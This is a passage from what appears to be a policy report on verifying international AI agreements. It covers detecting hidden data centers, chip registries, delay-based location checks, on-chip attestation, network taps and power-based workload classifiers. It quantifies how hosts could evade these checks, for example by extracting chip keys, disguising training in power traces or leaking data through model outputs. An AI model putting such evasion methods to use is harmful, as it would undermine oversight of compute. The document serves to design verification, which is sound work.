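Searching a whole country would raise far more false alarms than in the earlier 2,000-building example. Suppose ten of a country's 100,000 large buildings hide AI chips, and a detector finds all ten but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. About 1,000 of its 1,010 alarms would be false, so a flagged building would have a 1 percent chance of being a real violation. No government would accuse a rival on those odds, and few hosts would agree to a thousand visits.

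Checking electricity records as well as images would reduce false alarms. If the records wrongly flag 5 percent of ordinary buildings, and their errors are independent of the errors in the images, using both leaves 50 false alarms instead of 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and power records as independent, but this is probably too optimistic, because a factory that runs day and night may have both heavy cooling and a flat load. If the records also flagged 30 percent of the buildings wrongly flagged from images, 300 false alarms would remain.

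*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) uses electricity data to identify existing sites that consume enough power to mask a hidden cluster. It excludes data centers and cryptocurrency mines because it assumes an agreement would already cover them. A cluster of about 2,000 chips draws 3.3 megawatts, and the paper estimates that fewer than a thousand sites could easily mask that much, which is few enough for inspectors to work through.

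About 235,000 sites could hide a cluster of only 16 chips, but a host that used such small clusters would need many of them, and the verifier has to find only one. The paper calculates that with 130 clusters, or about 2,000 chips in all, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would find at least one with 95 percent probability. Reaching that probability would take about 5,400 visits, or nearly two years at 3,000 a year, and a training run can finish in a few months. The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognize a cluster when they visit the right site. If they did so only half the time, they would need twice as many visits.

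The meter readings themselves reveal little, but the method ends with inspectors visiting thousands of businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

### What a site computes

Outside monitoring reveals very little about the work a data center does. It can use the same chips and rooftop cooling units to train a new model or to answer users' questions. The communication between chips that marks a large training run stays on the internal network, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the traffic leaving the building to be modest and intermittent.

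Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. SatVu (2025), a thermal-imaging company, published an image of heat from the cooling systems and substations of a working "data centre" in Rockdale, Texas, but the site belonged to a bitcoin mining company. Epoch AI often cannot tell who is using a site, because AI companies rent capacity under confidential contracts. Its entry for Google's Omaha site names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative.

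A site's electricity use limits how much computation it can perform. Wasil and colleagues propose converting that use into an approximate number of operations, but warn that such estimates may reveal only large violations. At the rates in the table, a 100-megawatt site could perform at most about 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. If an agreement banned runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, the verifier would know that the site could have broken the rule, but not whether it had trained one forbidden model or run thousands of small permitted jobs. Power sensors inside the building could help the verifier tell which, but the host would have to allow their installation.

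Rules about capacity suit outside monitoring better. A verifier could use satellites to check that a state had stopped building a large data center, and a thermal image of a site that was supposed to be shut down should show no waste heat. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images in a similarly limited way, to evaluate states' declarations about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections.

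### Smaller and scattered targets

Skeptics can object that these detection methods work only while dangerous AI needs very large data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that compute thresholds may have to fall as algorithms improve, and they expect better hardware to fit the same compute into smaller facilities. Developers are also learning to divide a training run among several sites. In *Import AI 398*, Clark (2025) described Google DeepMind research that made such training about 100 times more bandwidth-efficient, which reduces the need for a single large data center.

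Splitting a run across sites does not automatically protect a cheater, because each extra site is another chance of discovery. Suppose a verifier has a 90 percent chance of finding one site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the host splits it into ten. If the verifier has a 20 percent chance of finding each smaller site, it has an 89 percent chance of finding at least one, so the host gains almost nothing. If the chance per site is 5 percent, the chance of finding at least one falls to 40 percent. The second case is more likely when the verifier relies on satellites alone, because visibility drops sharply below 10 megawatts.

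The objection is weaker for agreements about the largest models. IFP, an American think tank, cites a projection from the Electric Power Research Institute that a single training run could require between 4 and 14 gigawatts by 2030. A state secretly competing at that scale would have to hide the equivalent of several of today's largest data centers, or hundreds of sites near the 10-megawatt limit. Outside monitoring could therefore still provide strong evidence about who is training the most powerful models, even as it became useless for enforcing a fixed limit on capability.

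Intelligence agencies very likely see more than public researchers do, which Koopmanschap and Barten accept as a limitation of their analysis. Agencies can combine classified satellite images with intercepted communications, human sources and records of chip purchases. But their better cameras may add less than expected. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that aerial photographs can show details of a centimeter and still show only the outside of a building, and that a 1-megawatt data center can have the same chillers as a hospital. For small sites, an informant or a suspicious shipment of chips would probably help more than a sharper picture.

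IFP recommends that US agencies prioritize finding out where foreign competitors hold large amounts of compute and how they use it, much as the agencies already track nuclear material to support the International Atomic Energy Agency. IFP expects the agencies to be especially important if governments or companies want a deal before better verification technology is ready, because the agencies would then have to certify that the other side was complying. Outsiders could not check how good that certification was, and a country without comparable agencies would have to trust it.

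## Chip registries and location checks

Small data centers are hard to find from outside, so several proposals would have the verifier track chips instead of buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart) prefers this approach because developers can spread a training run over many sites, while AI chips come from only a few factories. A registry would list the chips, and the verifier would use location checks and random spot checks to test its accuracy.

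### Why chips can be counted

Very few firms can do any one of the main steps in making an AI chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic, the part of the chip that calculates. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the logic and supplies it with data. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins logic and memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at a comparable scale. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips.

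A secret chip factory is unlikely for now. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build, even though demand for AI chips is outrunning supply. Koopmanschap and Barten think no covert plant could make frontier chips today, but they expect this to change if the compute threshold falls so low that simpler chips are enough to break the rules.

This concentration helps only if the countries with the factories take part. China makes its own AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, so a registry shared by the United States and China would need production records from Chinese plants too.

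Chip production involves several companies, so a verifier can compare one company's count with another's. Suppose each chip of a certain model needs eight stacks of memory, and the memory makers report shipping 8 million stacks for it, enough for a million chips. If the packaging plant reports only 900,000 chips, the verifier can ask what happened to the other 800,000 stacks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents a rough public version of this accounting, with estimates of the logic, memory and packaging that leading chip designers use. One weakness is that every factory discards some faulty chips, and a dishonest one could record good chips as faulty, so inspectors would have to watch the plant destroy its scrap.

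### One chip's path through a registry

The factory starts a chip's registry entry by recording its serial number and type. The testing and packaging plants then report whether the chip passed and where they sent it. Counting chips at this stage may require inspectors inside the plants.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others through distributors and resellers. Chips are easiest to lose track of at the point of sale, because there are only a few major distributors but a great many small resellers around the world. If both seller and buyer had to report each transfer, a single false report would show up as a mismatch. The reports could also be compared with shipping papers and warehouse records. Even so, Avellar and Grunewald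 rate document checks as low in effectiveness, since companies can forge papers and hide behind obscure corporate structures.

When a chip reaches a data center, the operator reports its serial number, building and rack. The United States already requires similar reporting from data centers that hold one type of standing export authorization. These data centers must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

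If the operator sells the chip, it must update the registry with the new owner and location. Current US rules are weaker. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what resellers do with the chips unless they know a reseller intends to divert them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a stricter regime, in which the authorities would presume against any transfer to a buyer outside the agreement.

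Finally, a registry has to account for chips that break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a registry of 20 million chips would record about 90,000 replacements a year. If those chips had been falsely reported as broken, they could fill nine 10-megawatt data centers. The registry should therefore keep an entry open until the verifier has received the broken chip or seen it destroyed.

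### What is known about existing chips

Scher and Thiergart rate a registry as highly feasible within a year, but they knew of no central tracking of the chips already sold. The nearest substitute is Epoch AI's estimate of who owns them. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips (78 percent) to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July 2026 that Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners.

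Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Declarations from these five companies would therefore cover most of it.

These figures are much less certain than a registry's would be. Epoch AI starts from chip makers' revenue and divides the chips among customers using company statements, capital spending and analysts' estimates, without checking serial numbers. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. That error was larger than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the compute smuggled into China through 2025, 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million).

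The 20.2 million "chips" are also probably units of capacity, not physical chips, because Epoch AI estimates all the compute sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The gap between the number of chips and their capacity in H100s is growing. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the American firm Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPUs it makes for Google, with the combined capacity of 2 million H100s. A registry has to count physical chips, even though an agreement may set its limits in capacity.

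Ownership data does not show where chips are, because American companies often build data centers abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* therefore leaves location out. It also credits rented chips to the cloud company rather than the developer using them. In a newer estimate based on customs records, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. A verifier would still need to know which buildings hold the chips.

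### Starting late

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. At the working rate used earlier, a million H100s could perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in a month, the highest training limit in the four proposed agreements. One host is very unlikely to have all the missing chips, but a hundredth of them could still perform 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time.

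The number of missing chips will probably rise while governments wait. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at that pace, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would reach 50 million by the end of 2026. If 5 percent were missing in both years, that would be an increase from 1 million to 2.5 million. Chips made after an agreement begins can be registered at the factory, but for older chips the verifier depends on owners' declarations and its own investigations.

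If the factory controls hold, the hidden stock of chips stops growing once registration begins. These old chips then give a cheater a smaller advantage each year, as long as the registered stock keeps expanding. But if the agreement sets a fixed limit on training, the old chips don't become less dangerous over time, and better algorithms make them more dangerous.

### Measuring location by signal delay

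In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described it as impossible to know where a chip was, or who owned it, after export. Location checks address the first half of that problem. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. No signal can beat the top speed of the medium it travels through, so:

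distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the chip's reply reaches the landmark 10 milliseconds after the landmark sent its message, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers away. The total is divided by two because the 10 milliseconds include travel in both directions.

The usefulness of a reply-time check depends on the distance between the landmark and the places the verifier wants to rule out. All of mainland China is more than 1,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Singapore shows that the chip is not in mainland China. Beijing is only about 950 kilometers from Seoul, so a chip that sends the same reply to a landmark in Seoul could be in Beijing. To rule out mainland China from Seoul, the verifier would need a reply within about 3 milliseconds.

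The test can confirm that a chip is nearby, but not that it is far away. A slow reply may come from a distant chip, a congested network or a roundabout cable, and a host can always delay a reply on purpose. Each extra millisecond the chip spends signing also adds 100 kilometers to the radius of the circle in which it could be located. The verifier therefore has to treat a slow reply as a failed check that needs following up, not as proof of smuggling. Even a fast reply doesn't identify the building, who is using the chip or what they are using it for.

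A location check locates the chip's secret key, so a host that extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable states and that better ones would take at least two years. As a quicker alternative, they suggest enclosing existing chips in a tamper-proof case with a small security processor. This would take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit, and someone would have to find the chips before fitting the cases.

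The signal speed is also an assumption. Radio travels at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a verifier who suspected a radio link would have to widen the 1,000-kilometer circle to 1,500 kilometers.

With several landmarks, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also considers using records of past delays to pick the most probable location. This can narrow the area a lot, but the result is no longer physically guaranteed. A host with a private fiber line faster than the ordinary internet could make a chip look closer to a landmark than it is.

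A host that fears giving an enemy a list of targets could ask for a location check that reveals less. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure device beside the chip that contacts the landmark, possibly without identifying itself, and works out its own position. The device could then prove that it is inside an allowed area without revealing exactly where.

### Tests and products

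The best published measurement comes from *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), which timed signals between a rented cloud machine and measuring points around the world, then compared the delays with the machine's true location and 11 false ones. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delays ruled out nine of the false sites. They were consistent with the true site and the other two false ones, so a host could have claimed either of those two without being contradicted. Of the 169 measuring points that replied, one showed an impossibly short delay because its registered position was wrong. The method discarded it, but a verifier would need to check its measuring points as well as the chips.

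Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have built a rudimentary prototype of a location check for the H100. They also report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing a check based on delays to its own servers, reportedly starting with its newer Blackwell chips. They give no accuracy figure for either. They estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little compared with chip makers' profits. A bill before the US Congress would require location checks on exported chips.

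They also rate this method as highly effective and "not invasive", a better pair of ratings than they give any other location check. But they are writing about export enforcement, where the usual opponent is a smuggler. A state could attack the landmarks or try to extract keys, and it might object to having its chips answer servers run by a rival's company.

A chip also cannot respond to a location check until it is installed and connected to a network. Epoch AI assumes that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating, with the rest in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. A military cluster cut off from the internet could not respond to a distant landmark either.

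### Random spot checks

A verifier does not have to check every chip. If a share f of the registered chips is out of place and the verifier checks n chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fraction f of chips are out of place, the chance that n random checks find none of them is (1 − f)ⁿ. If 5 percent are out of place, 59 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

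The number of checks needed to detect missing chips depends on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the registry, so small diversions from a large stock are much harder to find. The table assumes 20 million registered chips, each equivalent to an H100.

| Chips out of place | Share of registry | Checks for a 95% chance | Training they could do in 30 days |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
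| 1,000,000 | 5% | 59 | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 598 | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 5,990 | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | About 60,000 | 10²⁴ FLOP |

Checking each state separately makes this easier. If a state held 2 million of the chips and moved 10,000, the missing share would be 0.5 percent, and 598 checks would be enough. Remote location checks could be done cheaply in such numbers, and could cover every connected chip. Doing the numbers of checks at the bottom of the table in person would be a large undertaking.

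The formula assumes that the verifier draws from the whole registry, that the host cannot predict which chips will be chosen or return a missing chip before the check, and that the check always recognizes a missing chip. Drawing 59 chips from one building would not be enough, because a cheating host may have removed the chips from a different building.

Inspectors may have trouble telling real chips from replicas. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the allegations, the scheme used nonworking replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers to stand in for equipment already shipped, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. If replicas fooled inspectors half the time, they would need 119 checks instead of 59. Switching on the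 sampled chips and having them sign a message with their secret keys would be a much better test than reading labels and serial numbers.

Honest mistakes can also cause discrepancies. If 1 percent of entries are wrong because of typing errors or unreported repairs, 59 checks have a 45 percent chance of finding at least one discrepancy even when the host has hidden nothing. One missing chip is therefore a reason to check more chips at the same site, but hardly enough to justify an accusation.

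Avellar and Grunewald propose checking chips without sending inspectors into the building. The US government would pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. They rate this as less invasive than a visit and equally effective. That seems plausible for catching chips smuggled across a border. It would work less well between rival states, because delivering a chip on time would show only that it was in the country, not that it had been in the declared building. A host with a secret data center in its own territory could probably remove one chip and deliver it within two days.

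Sampling the registry cannot find a chip that was never registered. If a host registers a million chips and leaves out another 50,000, every check can succeed while the 50,000 train a forbidden model. The verifier has to look for unregistered chips in other records, and customs data sometimes help. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap is good evidence that chips are missing, but a verifier would still have to find out where they went.

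## Attestation on the chip and monitoring devices beside it

A registry can show that 10,000 chips are in a declared building, but not whether they are training a forbidden model. The verifier also needs evidence about the computation, which involves the host's code, training data and model weights. Most proposals protect these secrets with hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the file. A host can therefore hand over hashes while a job is running and keep the files private. It cannot substitute different files later, because they would not match the hashes.

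A check would then go through four steps:

1. While a job runs, the AI chip or a device beside it records evidence of the work, usually as hashes.
2. The host declares what the job was and stores the matching files.
3. The verifier picks some of the records at random, and the host loads the matching files into a small cluster of computers that both sides guard.
4. The cluster repeats that part of the work and reports only whether the results match and whether the job obeyed the rules.

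### Reports signed by the chip

Attestation depends on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. In current products the chip's maker usually approves the software, although Baker and colleagues think the parties could transfer that authority to a verifier. The approved software can record each job and sign the record with a private key stored in the chip. For example, a signed report could confirm that a particular trained model came from particular code and data, each identified by its hash.

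Developers have already built and released a limited version of these reports. Guaranteeing that the reports are complete is harder, because a host that could delete a report, or run a job without generating one, could hide that job. Baker and colleagues outline a solution that keeps secure boot on permanently, but they list an important part of it as unsolved, namely how the software can reliably find the model and data in a chip's memory even if the host has disguised them.

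Confidential computing would let the verifier test a model as well as identify it. The host supplies its encrypted model, the verifier supplies its encrypted test questions, and the chip signs the result. If the program can output only "pass" or "fail", the verifier can extract very little else. Nvidia, Google and China's Huawei have built or announced versions, and the UK AI Security Institute has piloted the technology for safety evaluations with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. However, current products have had security failures.

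*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) makes a proposal that much of the later work on training logs builds on. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds part of the weights. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would pause the work, copy those weights to the host's storage, and save a hash of them where the host could not alter it. Because the weights change with every training step, the hash identifies one moment in one training run. The host would also keep a transcript of the run, with the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the whole model saved at intervals. If an inspector later found a hash on a chip, the host would have to provide the transcript of the training run it came from.

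One incriminating hash is enough, so the verifier can inspect a sample of chips instead of all of them. Shavit calculated how many inspections would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, if each chip saved a snapshot every ten days on average. For a host with 100,000 H100s and a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP, the number was 771 a year. For a limit of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly what OpenAI's GPT-3 took to train, it was 24,300, because a smaller run leaves traces on fewer chips. Both figures are for runs that reach at least twice the limit.

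The inspections are necessary because a host with unlimited physical access to a chip could probably defeat its logging. Shavit expects most such tampering to leave damage that an inspector would notice. A host that did not want inspectors in its data center could send the selected chips to a neutral site.

The built-in software in Shavit's method cannot easily distinguish AI training from other large jobs that run on AI chips, such as climate models, so Shavit would exempt some chips for now. Many chips already sold also lack the security features the method needs.

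### Network taps

A network tap records data outside the AI chip, so the verifier does not have to rely on the chip's own reports. Taps inside a cluster would log a random sample of the data that chips or servers exchange during a job, and a trusted computer would compare the sample with the host's declaration. Capturing everything that chips exchange would require manufacturers to redesign networking hardware that they often package with the chip. Taps farther from the chips are easier to install but miss more of the traffic. Either kind works only if the host leaves the traffic unencrypted or shares the keys.

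*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a tap at the boundary of the data center, an approach Harack and colleagues had earlier called a "digital perimeter". The device would send the verifier only hashes of the site's traffic. The hashes would travel over an optical fiber with a passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light, so the host could read its own copy and confirm that nothing else was going out. Both sides would contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so that neither could use them to send a hidden message.

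The verifier could later ask for the data behind any hash. If 0.1 percent of the host's records were false, 3,200 random requests would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

A boundary tap is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving, but it doesn't directly detect the work and cannot yet block every hidden message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that a host with 200,000 chips could, at worst, hide about 40 megabits per second in its models' ordinary answers. That would be enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The leak exists because repeated runs of the same calculation can differ slightly, so the verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies.

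The device is still a design. Its inventors have simulated part of it in software at about 39 megabits per second, while a single data center link often carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and they point out that other industries already use the individual components at full speed.

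### Re-execution in a jointly trusted cluster

Logs and taps produce hashes, and somebody has to check that the files behind them are genuine. Baker and colleagues describe doing this on a cluster of computers that the verifier supplies and secures, so it can trust the result. The host can trust that its files stay inside because it controls the cluster's connections to the outside and checks what people carry out.

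To check a training run, the cluster loads one saved copy of the model, trains it on the next stretch of declared data, and compares the result with the next saved copy. This need not take much hardware. Repeating 1 percent of a 10²⁵ FLOP run takes 10²³ operations, which 100 H100s could finish in a month at the working rate used earlier.

A host might invent a transcript that passes the test but does not describe what it really did. Researchers have fooled early versions of the method, which engineers first developed to settle who owned a model. Shavit's setting is harder because a state might spend more on a convincing fake than on the original training run. Shavit suggested that hosts commit to their data and settings before training begins and that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, but left a provably secure method to future research.

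Exact reproducibility would make faking harder because checkers would no longer have to tolerate small differences. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, many systems that run finished models already give bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. In 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software that does this for a leading model, reportedly with little loss of speed.

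The cluster also needs suitable chips. If a Chinese host used Huawei chips, an American verifier might fear that copies of those chips in the trusted cluster would produce false results. The host could convert its code to run on the verifier's chips, though the results might then match only approximately. Simulating the host's chips in software would avoid the conversion, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000-fold.

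Re-execution can establish that the host really did the work it declared. It cannot rule out that the same chips also did something else.

### Compute accounting

In compute accounting, the verifier estimates how much work the chips did in total and checks that the declared jobs add up to it. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and uses 40 percent of that capacity for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds):

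10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁵ operations

If the total should be 10²⁵ operations, a host that declares one job of 6 × 10²⁴ and another of 4 × 10²⁴ has accounted for all of them. If its declared jobs add up to only 7 × 10²⁴, the verifier should ask about the other 3 × 10²⁴.

The weak point is the 40 percent utilization figure, because each percentage point corresponds to 2.6 × 10²³ operations a month. If the verifier can measure utilization only to within three points, a host running at 43 percent could declare 40 percent and hide about 8 × 10²³ operations a month. That is slightly below 10²⁴, the threshold for the strictest ban on training runs in the four proposed agreements. But according to Koopmanschap and Barten, the same agreement would ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ and start regulating training at 10²². To rule out a hidden job of 10²² operations,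 the verifier would have to know utilization to within 0.04 of a percentage point.

The error grows with the size of the data center. With 100,000 chips, a three-point error would hide about 8 × 10²⁴ operations a month, enough to break the strictest ban in four days. The same host would need more than ten years to break the loosest ban, set at 10²⁷ operations. Compute accounting is therefore much better suited to limits near the frontier than to low ones.

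Honest hosts can also have totals that don't match. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later, so the chips do more operations than the training itself requires. If the chips repeated a third of the work, a run declared at 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵. The parties would have to agree in advance which operations count.

Every operation uses energy, but a power meter alone cannot establish the total, because the same reading can come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) is the most careful test so far. Its measurements of Nvidia A100 chips showed that two factors under the host's control affect the energy per operation: the number format (how many digits the chip uses for each value) changed it 13.5-fold,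 and the values themselves changed it almost twofold.

They then calculated the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading could fail to rule out, as a share of the chip's full capacity for declared work. The last column below applies their figures to the 10,000-chip example, but only as an illustration, because they studied single chips and gave no formula for a whole facility.

| What the verifier knows | Hidden work it cannot rule out | In the example, per month |
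|---|---:|---:|
| Power use, and the number format of the declared work | 116% | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 34% | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much energy as two AI workloads they measured | 7.1% | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Also that the chip was warm and in use throughout | 5.9% | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |

The first figure exceeds 100 percent because hidden work could use a faster number format than declared work. All four figures are upper bounds that a real host might not reach, but in a test on a real chip, Kimpson and colleagues hid work worth 41 percent of capacity without using more power than honest work could have used.

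Even the lowest figure in the table is above what the strictest proposed ban would allow, and it assumes that the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, which no method is yet ready to observe. If the clock speed is unknown, re-execution barely reduces the hidden share, which stays near 100 percent. Kimpson and colleagues also took their readings from the chip's own energy counter. A separate meter on the power cable would have its own errors and would include the electricity used for cooling.

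### Recognizing training from its signals

A verifier may not need an exact total if it can recognize the kind of work a chip is doing. Training and inference load a chip differently, and in 2026 several research teams tested whether a program could tell them apart.

The lowest-overhead method uses readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and did not measurably slow the chips. A more detailed monitoring tool that they cite makes jobs take at least 13 times as long. They also tested the classifier on 20 families of methods for disguising training, each time using a family it had not seen. It caught at least 90 percent of the training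 in 15 of the families, but only about 43 percent in the hardest case.

These results assume that the readings are genuine. The host's own software reports them, and Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, warn that a host could forge them. To bypass that software, they clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen. It detected at least 99 percent of training under three new disguises and between 48 and 88 percent under a fourth. An extra rule raised detection under the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

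Both methods require examples of forbidden work. The alternative is to record the host's permitted work and flag anything that looks different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 and detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. The method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

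One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each of 10,000 chips caused a false alarm every 8.8 hours, the verifier would receive more than 1,100 an hour. It would have to combine signals from many chips before sending anyone to investigate, and no one has tested that on a real cluster. Kimpson's model was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters (the numbers that make up its weights).

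The recording of permitted work is another weakness. When Kimpson left one kind of declared work out of the recording, the monitor flagged all work of that kind. An honest host would complain, so the verifier would soon learn of the mistake. When the recording contained training, the monitor could miss hidden training with no sign of a fault. The verifier would therefore have to watch the host make the recording and occasionally run known training to check that the monitor still worked.

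A single meter for the whole building would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. Chips that train together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. In simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a meter that took two readings a second detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes. The best disguise the paper found hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, the same disguise raised the compute needed to reach a given result by 93 to 267 percent.

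If that overhead held at larger scales, a host hiding a 10²⁵ FLOP run would need 2 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would make the extra work easier to find by other means. But these tests used an entirely simulated data center. Other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

### On-chip and add-on designs compared

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a design between the two approaches. A separate "guarantee processor" would monitor the AI chip and check its work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure around both would protect them from tampering. Manufacturers could build the parts into new hardware or retrofit them to existing chips.

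| Design | What the verifier learns | Whose hardware the parties must trust | Fits existing chips? | Can it disable the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed reports from the chip | What the chip ran, with secrets as hashes | The AI chip, its designer and its factory | Only those with strong enough security features | Only if combined with licensing |
| Taps inside the cluster | Whether sampled traffic fits the declaration | The tap and the computer that analyzes its data | Partly; the strongest version needs new networking hardware | No |
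| Tap at the boundary | Hashes of all data entering and leaving | No single processor, if the building has no other exit | Yes | No, although all traffic passes through it |
| Power sensors | The likely type of work, or a rough total | The sensor and the computer that analyzes its data | Yes | No |
| Guarantee processor in a secure enclosure | Whether the work obeyed agreed rules | The processor and the enclosure | In retrofitted versions | Yes, if the parties want it to |

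On-chip reports would give the most precise account of what a chip did, whereas external devices would measure it only indirectly. But a flaw in the chip's hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues cite an outside estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data center chips in 2023. Taps and sensors are cheaper to replace, and their makers can design them for security without slowing down the AI chip. A sensor for every chip would still require making and installing millions of devices. One per server rack would be far cheaper but less accurate.

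A device that can disable chips is more useful to the verifier but much less acceptable to a host that fears a cutoff in a crisis. A chip or server that blocks forbidden work would also address the problem of hidden data centers, because smuggled hardware couldn't be used to break the rules.

Baker and colleagues propose a compromise for licensing. A small, known group of the host's own chips would issue the permits, and the verifier would monitor every permit they issued. The verifier would then know which chips were running but could not stop them. The host would still have to keep spare permit-issuing chips somewhere very safe, in case an enemy sabotaged the first group.

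### Trust in the device

The designers of these systems hope to reduce the transparency-security trade-off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a guarantee processor meant to let a developer prove a claim about a model without revealing the details. If this worked, a host could show that a training run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP while disclosing little else.

The objection is that the host must first trust the device not to leak secrets, and the verifier must trust it to report accurately. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* cites a 2026 survey of ways to check how companies design and make chips. In that survey, Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, and that engineers cannot repair the hardware flaws in question once the chips leave the factory.

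Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, public design, watch its manufacture, and take apart a random sample of the finished devices. This is reasonable for a power sensor or a basic tap but much harder for a processor that has to analyze what an AI chip is doing. The boundary tap avoids this problem by letting each side check the other's components through passive splitters. It still depends on both sides trusting the cluster that later examines the data, and on guards ensuring that the building has no other connection.

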